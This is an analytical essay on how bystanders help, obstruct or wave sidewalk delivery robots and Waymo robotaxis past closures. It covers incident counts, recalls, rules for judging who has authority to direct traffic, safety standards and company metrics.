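The 95% range is wide, from about 17 to 250, because it is based on only three rescues. Even the lowest figure is above 13, although some kicks must have gone unreported and the routes the researchers watched may not have been typical. Help was probably more common than hostility in Pittsburgh, but a log of incidents would give the opposite impression because people don't call the city to report that a stranger freed a robot.

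The same filter affects the news. Uber Eats began using Avride robots in Philadelphia in March 2026, and within weeks The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that someone had kicked one. The paper would have been unlikely to report that a passer-by had helped one off a kerb.

### Chicago, Los Angeles and the campuses

Newer figures from Chicago conflict. Coco and Serve reported only a handful of safety incidents in 2025 over nearly 30,000 miles of sidewalk, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. City records show that a Coco robot was recovered from a canal in July and that three Serve robots were flipped in December, two while standing still and one while making a delivery. That is about one flipped robot for every 10,000 miles the two fleets covered.

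Residents reported far more trouble. By 8 December 2025, over 350 people had sent incident reports to a petition asking the city to pause the programme, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). The campaign's own page, No Sidewalk Bots' *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots* (2025), reports that more than 900 people had used its incident field by February 2026.

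The campaign asked for complaints. Some people wrote that they were worried about surveillance, and others described collisions, obstruction or problems for disabled people. The companies counted safety incidents while residents reported whatever bothered them, so the two totals can differ a hundredfold without either being false. Most of the residents' examples also concern robots obstructing people, so they are of little use for estimating how often people obstruct robots.

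Neither total includes the times people helped a robot. The city could start collecting that data fairly easily, because two of its departments already review monthly reports from Coco and Serve, according to WBEZ (2026). The companies' operators see many of the rescues through the robots' cameras and could log them.

The closest thing to a count for Los Angeles comes from the small neighboring city of West Hollywood, where Marohn (2025, *Navigating Shared Space*) recorded how 25 pedestrians reacted to Serve's robots. Eleven changed their path, five slowed down or stopped, and nine did nothing noticeable. So 16 of the 25, or 64%, made some adjustment. (Marohn also gives 64% as the share who carried on without significant adjustment, which doesn't match the count of nine.) With so few observations, the true share could be anywhere from about 45% to 80%. These pedestrians were accommodating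 the robots, and Marohn did not report anyone helping a stuck one.

The campus research has a similar gap. AZTrans' *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (2022) examined robots in ordinary service on the Northern Arizona University campus. According to Weinberg and colleagues, the researchers looked at swerves, sudden stops and how narrowly people and robots missed each other, and found that pedestrians and cyclists changed course to avoid collisions. More recent campus figures on help, such as the 29 helpers at the puddle, come from experiments in which researchers decided when and where the robot would need help.

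### Fifteen minutes on the tracks in Miami

All the rescues so far were fairly safe for the rescuers. In January 2026 a Coco robot stopped on a railway crossing in Miami, and a Brightline passenger train destroyed it. Guillermo Dapelo, who was walking his dogs and filmed the crash, said the robot had been there for about 15 minutes. Fox Business' *Video captures train smashing into food delivery robot* (2026) includes his account and Coco's statement that the robot had a rare hardware failure while crossing. It was not making a delivery. Nobody was hurt, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026).

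Reports differ on where and when the train hit the robot. Knese (2026), in *Delivery robot hit by Brightline train after getting stuck on tracks*, reported a collision in Fort Lauderdale on a Friday. Dapelo's account puts the crash in Miami at about 8 p.m. on Thursday 15 January. Fox 7 Austin's *Brightline train crushes delivery robot stuck on tracks in Miami* (2026) published his account on Friday afternoon, so the crash he described could not have happened that evening. The incident database and Lassen (2026), in *Congressman wants answers on train-vs.-delivery-robot incident*, also give Miami and 15 January. Knese doesn't name the robot's company or give the calendar date, and quotes different residents, so that report either has the wrong city and day for the Miami crash or describes another one.

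The difference matters because Knese says that bystanders were "unable to intervene". In Miami they had about 15 minutes to intervene, and one of them, an Uber Eats courier, phoned Coco to say where the robot was. The train came within minutes. Coco says that human "safety pilots" monitor its robots in real time, so its staff may already have known. It isn't clear from news reports whether anyone at the company warned the railway. Calling the railway would have been more useful than calling Coco, because only the railway could have stopped the train.

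Walking onto the tracks to push the robot would have been far more dangerous. The woman in Pittsburgh took about a minute to work out why her robot was stuck, and a train at 60 miles per hour travels a mile in that time. A robot with a hardware failure might not have rolled when pushed, and a person straining to move it may not look up. Avride's robots cost about $10,000, according to the Inquirer, and Coco's presumably cost about the same, but saving one does not justify risking a life.

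Leaving the robot there was also risky, because hitting it could damage a train. Patronis (2026), a congressman from Florida, wrote to the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, that he could imagine a far more severe collision. He also asked whether the agency's rules required this one to be reported. A larger obstacle makes it more urgent to warn the railway, but the tracks are no safer for a bystander.

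Pushing the robot clear would have counted as recovery help. Coco said its robots crossed those tracks several times a day, so the company meant them to be there. The most dangerous help in any of these cases would therefore not have taken the robot past a limit its designers set, but it would have put the bystander on a railway line with a train due.

This is also a problem for designers who want robots to ask for help, because the "HELP ME" message that worked at the grate could draw a stranger onto the tracks. A robot that stops on a railway or in a traffic lane should warn people to keep away, and it needs its location to choose the right message. This is easier than recognising police tape because the robot's map should contain the crossing. The screen or speaker must also still work after the fault that stopped the robot.

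### How much of the help crosses a boundary

The street studies record 22 cases of someone physically helping a robot. Among the helpers were the passer-by who pressed a button in England and the five people or groups Dobrosovestnova saw in Tallinn. Moving an obstacle counts here as a substitute action because the robots had no arms to do it themselves.

| Where | Recovery help | Substitute action | Boundary-crossing help |
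|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok videos | 7 pushes | 6 buttons pressed or obstacles moved | None identified |
| Pittsburgh | 2 robots moved out of holes | 1 tube lifted | None |
| Tallinn | 3 robots freed from snow | 1 scooter moved, 1 button pressed | None |
| England | None | 1 button pressed | None |
| Total | 12 | 10 | 0 |

The table excludes the two boys in Pittsburgh who pushed a robot they thought was stuck, because they may have been playing. It also excludes the Miami courier who phoned the operator, because a phone call doesn't move the robot or do its task.

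The 11 people in the videos who tried to direct a robot are harder to classify. One video shows the Hollywood crossing, the only identifiable case in these counts of someone helping a robot past its designers' limits. In another, a person tried to direct a robot out of a marching band it had wandered into. Most of the rest could have been harmlessly encouraging a robot at a green light or signaling it to cross when it had good reason to wait, but Yu and colleagues don't describe them in enough detail to tell.

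The zero in the table is less reassuring than it looks. Even if the 22 cases were a random sample of all the help that people give, boundary-crossing help could make up as much as 13% of the total and still have a 5% chance of not appearing:

1 − 0.05^(1/22) ≈ 13%

The cases Yu and colleagues collected are not a random sample. The researchers wanted to know what robots had trouble doing, so they grouped obstacles together whether or not somebody had put them there to keep people out. The obstacles that pedestrians moved could therefore include both a builder's barrier and a fallen scooter.

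Boundary-crossing help could also be rare because robots seldom stop at boundaries. Suppose a robot meets a hundred potholes, snowdrifts and crossing buttons for every closed footway or locked door, and people are equally willing to help at all of them. About one act of help in a hundred would then cross a boundary. The expected number among 22 acts would be about 0.2, so the table would probably look the same as it does now.

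Harvard students let a delivery robot through a locked door, which gives some reason to think bystanders might help robots past boundaries. So a company can't infer from the street counts that bystanders will respect them. It would need to know how often robots stop at a closure with people nearby, and what those people do. An operator's log could provide this information if it recorded what stopped the robot each time and whether someone helped.

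### Whether obstruction offsets help

If people stop robots about as often as they help them, the two balance in one sense, because most obstruction delays a robot and most help saves it time. In Pittsburgh, a mother and her four children stood around a robot for over a minute, and it drove on when they left. The woman with the phone saved another robot perhaps several minutes of waiting for staff. Neither encounter changed the kinds of situation in which the robots operated.

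Helping a robot past a boundary affects where robots operate more than obstructing one does. When someone lifts the tape for a robot at a crime scene, its operating envelope expands to include crime scenes. Kicking a robot on another street, or placing a cone in front of a robotaxi, doesn't reverse that expansion and usually delays only one vehicle on one occasion. To narrow the envelope, people would have to keep robots out of an entire type of place.

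Some obstruction also takes robots past the limits their designers set. The robots that people threw into a dumpster or set down away from their routes ended up in places their designers had never specified. The Coco robot in the canal was certainly in such a place, although the report doesn't say how it got there.

Residents who organise can restrict where robots operate far more than people who attack single robots. When Coco and Serve wanted to expand across Chicago's 1st Ward, 83.7% of the residents who answered a survey strongly disagreed, WBEZ reports. The alderman, Daniel La Spata, then announced that he would not allow the expansion. The survey may overstate the opposition, because people with strong feelings are more likely to respond.

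Obstructing a robot can also be the right thing to do. The person who tried to turn the robot out of the marching band had good reason to interfere. If an officer had stood in front of the Hollywood robot, that would have counted as obstruction, but it would have kept the robot outside the police line.

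## Whose directions a driverless vehicle should follow

Police officers, road workers and school crossing guards can overrule a traffic light by hand, so a driverless car on a public road has to follow their directions. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has asked Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, to report behaviours including failing to follow people authorised to direct traffic.

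Any system that can follow these directions can also follow someone who has no right to give them, because an officer and a prankster can make the same arm movement. If a car obeyed everyone, anyone could wave it into a closed street. Ignoring everyone would prevent that, but the car would then stay at a red light while an officer waved it on, perhaps with a fire engine behind it. A human operator doesn't solve this problem, since the one in Hollywood also followed a wave.

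### From a raised arm to a decision

Suppose a traffic light is stuck on red and a woman in a yellow vest is standing in the junction, beckoning. A driverless car's software has to pick her out from the other people and work out whether she is beckoning to this car or the one in the next lane. Then it has to interpret the gesture. If a bus passes between them, the car has to keep following her last instruction until she comes back into view.

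When a woman in a vest waves a driverless car through a red light, the car has to determine whether she is entitled to direct traffic. She could be a police officer, a road worker or a cyclist who has stopped to help. If she is entitled to direct traffic, her signal should overrule the light, though the car must still wait for any pedestrian in the road. If the software can't tell, the car can stay where it is and call a remote operator, who sees her through the same cameras and may be unsure too.

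Small errors add up over these steps. Suppose the software notices her, reads the signal, remembers it and judges her authority, and gets each of these right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all four right

0.98⁴ ≈ 92%

of the time, and goes wrong about once in 13 encounters.

Authority is especially hard to judge because many people who wave at cars aren't directing traffic. They are hailing a taxi, or letting the car go first. Let b be the share of gesturing people who have authority, and suppose the software accepts 95% of them and wrongly accepts 5% of everyone else. The probability that a person it accepts really has authority is

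0.95b / (0.95b + 0.05(1 − b))

If one in ten people has authority to direct the car, 68% of those it obeys will have that authority. In the middle of a junction, where perhaps nine in ten have it, the figure rises to 99%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the place where someone stands can be better evidence of authority than a vest. However, a person who wants to fool a car will also stand in the junction.

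Gesture-recognition software could score well at telling "stop" from "go" in clips of uniformed actors and still follow directions from a cyclist in a high-visibility vest. A more useful test would include people without authority and people who disappear behind a bus mid-signal. It would also count missed orders separately from false ones, because the two errors cause different kinds of harm.

### What failed in November 2026

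On 19 November 2026 Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA. Both appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Such a recall is a formal notice of a defect, which the company usually fixes with a software update.

One recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed the officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. Together, the accounts suggest that the car stopped for the officer and set off again once the officer was out of view. If so, the software detected the officer, interpreted the signal correctly and treated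 it as binding, and its only error was to stop applying the signal too soon.

Waymo's cars had made a similar mistake before. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off before it had switched off its flashing lights or pulled in its stop arm. In both cases, the cars started moving before the order to stop had been lifted. Waymo finished updating its software for hand signals on 6 November, before it filed the recall. The update may have solved the problem, but Claims Journal reports that most of the school bus violations now under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed its fix for them.

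The same day, a Waymo tried to get past the police on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break, holding traffic behind patrol cars while someone cleared debris ahead. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes a video filmed by a passenger in the front row of traffic. The Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. A patrol car swerved into the gap, and the Waymo returned to the stopped lane. Rivers adds that it had briefly driven onto the shoulder.

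Nobody in these accounts gave the car a hand signal, so the update for intersections may not have applied. The officers directed traffic with their flashing lights and the position of their cars. Drivers who have never met a traffic break can usually work out what it means. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, remembers being confused by his first one and staying behind the police. The Waymo seems to have treated the patrol cars as an obstacle to get around. The danger was to anyone working ahead who believed the road was empty. According to Potter, the highway patrol had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident. The reports don't mention whether a remote operator was watching.

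The second recall concerns cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving in them. Rivers reports that Waymo's filing lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, without a collision or an injury. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes one episode on 5 November, when three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame.

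An earlier recall helps explain how this happens. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane, according to the company's account in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible faults. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding another hazard on the freeway. Better detection would correct the first fault but might not correct the second, because the car could have detected every cone and still driven between them.

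Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo on Route 101 that month when it tried to merge into other lanes, went through the cones and sped up. In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), he recalls highway patrol officers chasing them in a car and shouting "Stop Waymo". The Waymo eventually left the construction zone and took an exit. If his account is right, the officers were giving it a spoken order from behind, which software that reads gestures would have missed.

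California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. A DMV spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, that the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working, despite restrictions and corrective measures after the May incidents. The attempt to pass the traffic break also contributed to the ban. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Before letting the cars back on California's freeways, the DMV wants proof that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Staying off freeways removes the immediate danger, but Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem when it filed the recall.

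These incidents bear on bystanders only indirectly, by showing how hard it still is for a car to follow directions from people whose authority is beyond doubt. None of them involved bystander help. Nobody is reported to have moved a cone for the cars or waved them into a closure, and the officers on Interstate 280 and Route 101 were trying to stop them.

### When the person has no authority

Reports of civilians sending a robotaxi somewhere it shouldn't go are much harder to find. The coverage of the November recalls contains none, whether by moving cones, waving a car past a closure or directing traffic when the lights were out. Hogan asks what would happen if someone other than a police officer waved a robotaxi through a red light, but he doesn't describe a case where this happened.

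This may mean that it seldom happens, or that nobody writes it down. A robotaxi that follows a stranger's wave and gets through safely gives a passer-by little to film. If it runs a red light, NHTSA could receive a report of a traffic violation that doesn't mention the stranger. As people retold the story of the Hollywood crossing, they left out the bystander in much the same way.

There is better evidence that people without authority can make robotaxis stop. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who has been pulling his Toyota in front of Waymos and penning them in with traffic cones. The cars treat the cones as marking places they may not enter. He also throws eggs at the cars, seven times in October alone. The district attorney's office declined to press charges because the cars weren't damaged, though it is looking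 for a legal way to make him stop.

His own car contributed to the effect, so the incidents don't show that a cone alone would have been enough. They do show that a cone has the same effect on the software whoever puts it there, since the man in Denver didn't need to wear a uniform or signal. A cone properly closes a lane only if a road authority or its contractor placed it, and its shape and colour don't prove that one did.

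Waymo's cars in the Bay Area stayed put for cones that a man with a grievance had set out, yet seven Waymo cars elsewhere drove between cones protecting a freeway work site. The speeds were different, and on the freeway the software may have been trying to avoid something else. Still, a company can't assume that a car easily stopped by a prank will stop reliably when safety depends on it.

### Three rules and their costs

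The simplest rule is for the car to obey only people who look official. It would then ignore most pranksters, but it would also ignore a plain-clothes officer who steps into the road, and it would obey anyone who buys the right vest. Under another rule, the car would stop for anyone but go only for someone whose authority it has verified. Under a third, it would refer every signal to a remote operator.

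The case for treating "stop" and "go" differently rests on the cost of a mistake. Let q be the probability that the person has authority. If the car obeys a false go-ahead it makes a wrongful crossing, which costs W. If it refuses a genuine one it blocks the road, which costs B. Going is the better choice only when (1 − q)W is less than qB, or

q > W / (W + B)

If a wrongful crossing is 99 times as bad as a blocked road, the car should be more than 99% sure that the person directing it has authority before it goes. But if ignoring a real order to stop is 99 times as bad as stopping for nothing, the car should stop whenever there is more than a 1% chance that the person has authority.

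To compare the three rules with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people signal a fleet to stop and 1,000 signal it to go, and 900 in each group have authority. Under the first rule, the software accepts 95% of the officials and 5% of the others. Under the second, it stops for everyone but goes only for people who pass a stricter check, which 70% of officials and 1% of others do. Under the third, the operator is right 98% of the time.

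| Rule | Genuine stops ignored | False stops obeyed | Genuine go-aheads refused | False go-aheads obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey only people who look official | 45 | 5 | 45 | 5 |
| Stop for anyone, go only for verified people | 0 | 100 | 270 | 1 |
| Ask an operator every time | 18 | 2 | 18 | 2 |

The second rule prevents nearly all the dangerous mistakes but leaves cars standing needlessly 370 times. If a needless stop is more than about a twentieth as bad as a dangerous mistake, the operator does better with the first rule in this example, despite its 20 dangerous mistakes.

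That comparison leaves out the time the operator takes. Officers often direct traffic by hand because something has gone wrong over a wide area, such as a power cut, so many cars would call at once. If 200 cars call 20 operators and each call takes 30 seconds, the last car waits five minutes for an answer, with other traffic stuck behind it. A car on a freeway can't wait even 30 seconds to find out whether to stop. It has to start slowing down before the operator answers, so a workable version of the third rule has to include half of the second.

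The asymmetric rule works poorly for go-aheads in emergencies. If an officer wants a robotaxi out of the way of an ambulance, refusing could be as harmful as a wrongful crossing. When W and B are equal, the threshold falls from 99% to 50%, so the car should move for someone who is more likely than not an officer. It would need to recognise the ambulance as well as the person.

Stopping isn't always safe either. An order to stop has to mean stopping at the nearest safe place, so that nobody can halt a car on a railway crossing by raising a hand. A passenger may also be frightened of the person outside. The eggs and cones in Denver cost Waymo only about $2,000 in total, according to a company representative, but that figure doesn't measure how it feels to sit in a car that a stranger has blocked in.

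### When the order ends

The Denver cones and the collision at the intersection call for opposite fixes. If an order to stop expires when the person who gave it is out of sight, a car may drive off while an officer is hidden behind a truck. But if the car must wait for that person to lift the order, someone can put down a cone, leave, and hold the car there indefinitely.

An operator could settle most such cases by looking at the scene after the car has stopped. If the car lost sight of the officer, it would stay still until the operator found a positive reason to release it, such as traffic flowing normally again. This relies on the operator when a delay does the least harm. It wouldn't have helped in Hollywood, where the robot had already stopped and the operator misread the scene.

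### Checking a go-ahead

Officials in California can now reach driverless-car companies without relying on anyone to interpret hand signals. The DMV updated its rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave or stay out of, Sierra Daily News reports. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, the company has two minutes to direct its cars out or away, and must respond to calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds.

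This suits a fire or a large police operation, but it is slow for a traffic break. A car at 65 miles per hour covers more than two miles in two minutes, and the officers on Interstate 280 had a hazard to clear and several lanes to hold. They used their patrol cars because those were already there. Agencies can send information about planned roadworks beforehand. Scott Moura, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told ABC7 that agencies doing highway construction are feeding data into exchanges that connect to vehicles.

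A false message would do more damage than a false cone, because it could keep every car in a fleet out of a district. But it would be harder to send than a cone is to place, if the companies check who is calling.

The zones are meant to keep cars out, but permission to proceed is the instruction that most needs verifying. An officer who wants a car to pass a closure could also use the phone line to tell the operator directly. A call would take longer than a wave, but it would be more reliable evidence for the operator. The extra time would be worthwhile at a police line but impractical at a busy junction, where an officer may wave on hundreds of cars in an hour.

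Even a verified instruction can take a vehicle beyond what its designers planned for. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that police, first responders or the state's transport department may need to send heavy driverless trucks off a freeway and onto an alternate route outside their normal one. Their authority to do this doesn't make the truck any better at driving there. Hogan raises a similar problem with robotaxis: an officer's detour could put them on a highway where they aren't allowed. Since 11 November, that could happen to any Waymo that a Californian officer directs up a freeway ramp. The car should then stop somewhere safe and call an operator, because the officer may know the road is clear without knowing what the car is allowed to do.

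Enforcement may push companies to make their cars obey directions too readily. Since 1 July, California police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless vehicle breaks traffic law, and the DMV can then require the manufacturer to correct the behaviour, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. An officer can report a car that ignores their signal, but there may be no officer nearby when a car obeys an impostor. Companies will therefore probably hear more about the orders their cars missed than about the ones they shouldn't have followed.

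### Help that needs no permission

Much of the help that civilians give to traffic requires no authority. If the law lets drivers treat a dead traffic light as an all-way stop, a robotaxi may cross when its turn comes, regardless of who is waving. A resident's wave is then useful as a hint that other drivers are waiting for the car. The car needs to verify the person's authority only if following the signal would override a limit, such as a red light or a closed lane. Under this version of the rule, a passer-by could still wave a stopped delivery robot over a crossing it is allowed to use, but not under police tape.

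A rule about signals doesn't help, however, when somebody moves the barrier, because the software then has no signal to check. Bystanders are most likely to help a sidewalk robot across a boundary this way, because lifting a barrier is easier than explaining to a machine that it may pass. The robot could guard against this by keeping a record of what stopped it. If a barrier was across the footway a minute ago and is now gone, and someone is standing nearby, that is a reason for the robot to wait and ask its operator whether the footway has reopened.

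## Whether safety cases allow for help from bystanders

A company is more likely to build that kind of record into its robots if someone requires it to explain what happens when a passer-by moves a barrier. That explanation would naturally go in the robot's safety case. No sidewalk delivery company appears to have published a safety case, so outsiders have to judge from the standards and laws, what the companies write about their safety work, and the figures they release.

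### What the standards require

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products written mainly with driverless road vehicles in mind, requires a company to make a safety case. It sets no pass mark, but the company's argument must address long lists of topics or explain why they don't apply. These include misuse by people outside the vehicle and what happens when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain. The company must also choose measurements, called safety performance indicators, to check in service whether its claims still hold. A company that followed UL 4600 but never considered people who lift barriers would have an obvious gap in its argument. However, the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

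ISO 21448 covers road vehicles, so it doesn't formally apply to a robot on a footway, but its method suits the problem because it deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. Engineers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that lead a working system to behave unsafely. A raised police tape is a good candidate. The standard includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse" but excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, so it probably covers a stranger who lifts the tape to help but may not cover a prankster. The robot detects the same clear path in both cases, so a company would gain very little by using the exclusion to ignore pranksters.

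ISO 34503 gives engineers a common vocabulary for writing an operational design domain. The vocabulary includes temporary features such as roadworks, so a company can use it to exclude worksites. However, it describes what is on the street, and the street may look ordinary once someone has moved the barrier. To cover that case, the company would need to add its own attribute, such as whether a barrier stood there a few minutes ago.

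The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, such as machines that fetch things at home or carry people, so it fits a delivery robot on a public street poorly. The ISO 4448 series covers mobile robots in public places, but its first part is a technical report, a type of ISO document that contains no requirements.

The EU's Machinery Regulation has more force because it is law, due to apply from January 2027. Manufacturers must assess the risks of a machine's intended use and of its reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the instructions that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". After the Harvard experiment, a manufacturer would struggle to claim it couldn't predict that someone would hold a door for a delivery robot. But it could argue that a person who lifts a tape isn't using the robot at all. The regulation also requires that a remote supervisor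 of autonomous mobile machinery can receive alerts about dangerous situations and stop the machine. When someone moves a barrier, this helps only if the opening triggers an alert.

### What the law adds

South Korea certifies outdoor mobile robots under its Intelligent Robots Act. A robot that weighs more than 100 kg may travel at up to 10 km/h and a lighter one at up to 15, as 전 (2026), in *장마철에도 25분만에 '띵동'…로봇, 배달시장 '게임체인저' 부상*, explains. Woowa Brothers, which runs the Korean delivery platform Baemin, has just brought its robot under that threshold. According to Ko (2026), in *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot*, the new model weighs 8% less than the old one and can reach 15 km/h. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so at top speed the new robot has about twice the energy of the old one:

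0.92 × (15/10)² ≈ 2.1

Limits on a robot's weight and speed reduce how badly it could hurt someone at a worksite, but they don't stop it from entering the worksite.

Urbanism Next's *Piloting Sidewalk Delivery Robots in Pittsburgh, Miami-Dade county, Detroit, and San Jose* describes a growing number of US state bills that legalise delivery robots. Florida's statute is fairly typical. The robot must obey traffic and pedestrian signals, have brakes and carry a plate with its operator's contact details. The company must insure it and actively control or monitor it. The statute defines the operator as the business, or its agent, that controls or monitors the robot, so a passer-by who waves it on doesn't become its operator. This keeps responsibility with the company, as Serve accepted after the Hollywood incident. But the company doesn't have to write a safety case or record that a passer-by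 waved the robot on.

Accident reporting is unlikely to fill the gap, because reports usually follow harm, and nobody has a reason to report a robot that a stranger waved safely through a closure. Even after the Miami train collision, Patronis had to ask federal investigators whether a report was due and whether they were studying autonomous vehicles at railway crossings.

### Serve's account of its own safety work

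Serve has described its safety process in some detail. Streeter writes that the company runs a safety management system, a set of policies and procedures for finding and reducing risks. This description is not a safety case, because it explains how the company works on safety without showing that its robots are safe enough.

The process starts from a definition of harm that Serve borrows from injury epidemiology, which studies how energy passes from an object into a human body. Serve considers collisions, burns and electric shocks. This is a sensible way to set a speed limit or a braking distance, but it doesn't cover the harm the Hollywood robot could have done. The robot passed under the police tape without transferring energy to anyone, but it could have harmed a police operation, which isn't on a list of ways to injure a person.

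Serve's system for sorting events may also leave out boundary crossings. If a robot detects that it can't get through, or that its safety limits prevent it from moving, the system flags this and a remote supervisor guides it "without escalation". If the robot detects an impact, the event is always escalated and gets a root-cause analysis. A robot that stops at a barrier belongs in the first group. If a bystander then opens the barrier and the supervisor drives the robot through without hitting anything, the event could stay in that group, and nobody would have to ask why the robot entered. The Hollywood incident was reviewed because a man with a camera posted footage of it.

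Before it launches in a city, Serve identifies hazards and decides how much risk it will accept. Those hazards could include a bystander opening a closure, but Streeter doesn't list them.

### What the companies count

The most impressive recent figure comes from Woowa Brothers, which reports that its robots in the Gangnam district of Seoul cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) and *Baemin’s delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own* (Lim, 2026) both attribute the figure to the company. One remote operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three when the service began in February 2025, and remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about one-eighth of their initial level.

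The headline presents a share of distance as a share of journeys, which is a much stronger claim. Suppose, using invented figures, that an average trip is 1 km long and an operator who steps in typically drives the robot for 20 metres. The 0.8% of distance under human control would then average 8 metres a trip, or 0.4 interventions, so as many as 40% of journeys could involve an operator. Stops at crossings and barriers are short, so a measure based on distance understates how often operators step in.

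A bystander's help hardly affects a company's figure for distance driven without human intervention. Pressing a crossing button covers no distance. If someone slides a barrier aside and the robot drives through the worksite by itself, that distance most naturally counts as driven without intervention, so going past a limit its designers set could slightly improve the company's record.

The total number of interventions can also rise while the rate per delivery falls. Woowa's monthly autonomous distance has grown about 125-fold, from 56 km to more than 7,000 km, while the average distance per order rose by 17%. If these figures are roughly comparable, the number of deliveries grew about 107-fold. With one-eighth as many interventions per delivery, operators would step in about 13 times as often each month as at the start.

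Serve's chief executive prefers to count completed orders. In *Building Robots in Public*, Kashani (2026) writes that the company's robots deliver 99.8% of the orders they pick up. An order counts as delivered even if a stranger pulled the robot out of a hole on the way. The Hollywood robot had already dropped off its meal, so its crossing wouldn't have affected this figure.

Kashani mentions that crossing and, unlike most later accounts, includes the person who waved. He lists it among events that attract attention out of proportion to their "statistical rarity". Together, the robots travel farther each day than the distance from New York to Los Angeles, roughly 2,800 miles. At that rate, something that happens once in 100,000 miles happens about ten times a year, so he and his critics can both be right about how rare it is.

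Serve's newest claim, announced in December 2026, is that new software had cut supervisor interventions by a third and raised speeds by more than 50% in difficult, crowded places, according to Rojas (2026) in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*. Rojas is a second-hand source and not an especially careful one. He writes in his headline that remote staff steer the Seoul robots through "every crosswalk", which Woowa's figures don't support. btw.media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot* also points out that the public record contains no rate of remote assistance for Serve's deliveries, so the starting point for the fall in interventions is missing. Serve had earlier estimated in Sherwood News that its robots could navigate over 80% of their environment autonomously, but a share of the environment can't be converted into interventions per delivery.

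Even with a starting point, the fall would have more than one possible explanation. Let m be the number of times robots get into difficulty and h the share of these that a bystander resolves before a supervisor steps in. Then

supervisor interventions = m × (1 − h)

If h rose from 10% to 40%, interventions would fall by a third even if the software didn't improve. There is no sign that this happened at Serve, where new navigation software is the more likely cause of the drop. But if a company needed fewer supervisors for a fleet of robots that ask for help, like Maggie, it would have to record how often pedestrians helped to know how much of the saving came from them.

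### Who would notice the help

None of these companies has published how many times bystanders have helped its robots. Serve Robotics tracks concerns that people raise and follows a set process to review them, but someone who has just helped a robot through a gate is unlikely to raise a concern.

On-site operators, who are best placed to notice when bystanders help a robot, have been leaving the street. When Woowa ran robots in a lakeside park in 2022, it assigned each robot one remote operator and one on site, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Now Baemin Robots Deliver Even in Parks*. The operator on site would have seen nearly everything passers-by did. An operator who divides an hour equally among 20 robots has three minutes for each, and Woowa's operators no longer try to watch every robot. Lee reports that the system now assigns them particular tasks when a robot needs intervention.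 If a passer-by solves the problem before the system assigns a task, the operator may never look at that robot.

The robots' cameras could still capture much of this help. A company's software could flag each time an obstacle that had stopped a robot moved while a person was beside it, and staff could review a sample. The company wouldn't need to identify the person, which matters because the Los Angeles police have already obtained footage from Serve's robots.

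### How many crossings to expect

Without a count, a company can still work out what it would need to know. A bystander helps a robot across a boundary only if several things happen in turn:

crossings = stops at boundaries × chance someone is near × chance they act × chance the act opens the boundary × chance the robot or operator proceeds

Here "opens" includes a gesture that makes a closed way seem open, like the wave in Hollywood. Each chance applies only to the cases that got through the step before it, which is why multiplying them is legitimate. With invented figures for one month,

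1,000 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 3

A bystander is nearby at 500 of the 1,000 stops. The bystander acts at 150 of those, and the boundary opens at 30 of the 150. The robot goes through the boundary at three of those 30.

The evidence for these factors is uneven:

| Factor | Invented value | What evidence exists |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at boundaries | 1,000 a month | None public; company logs could supply it |
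| Someone is near | 0.5 | None for these stops; robots' cameras could measure it |
| They act | 0.3 | Harvard and Ghent for doors; nothing comparable for tape or worksites |
| The act opens the boundary | 0.2 | No general rate; holding a door usually works, waving may not |
| Robot or operator proceeds | 0.1 | Single incidents such as Hollywood, with no count of refusals |

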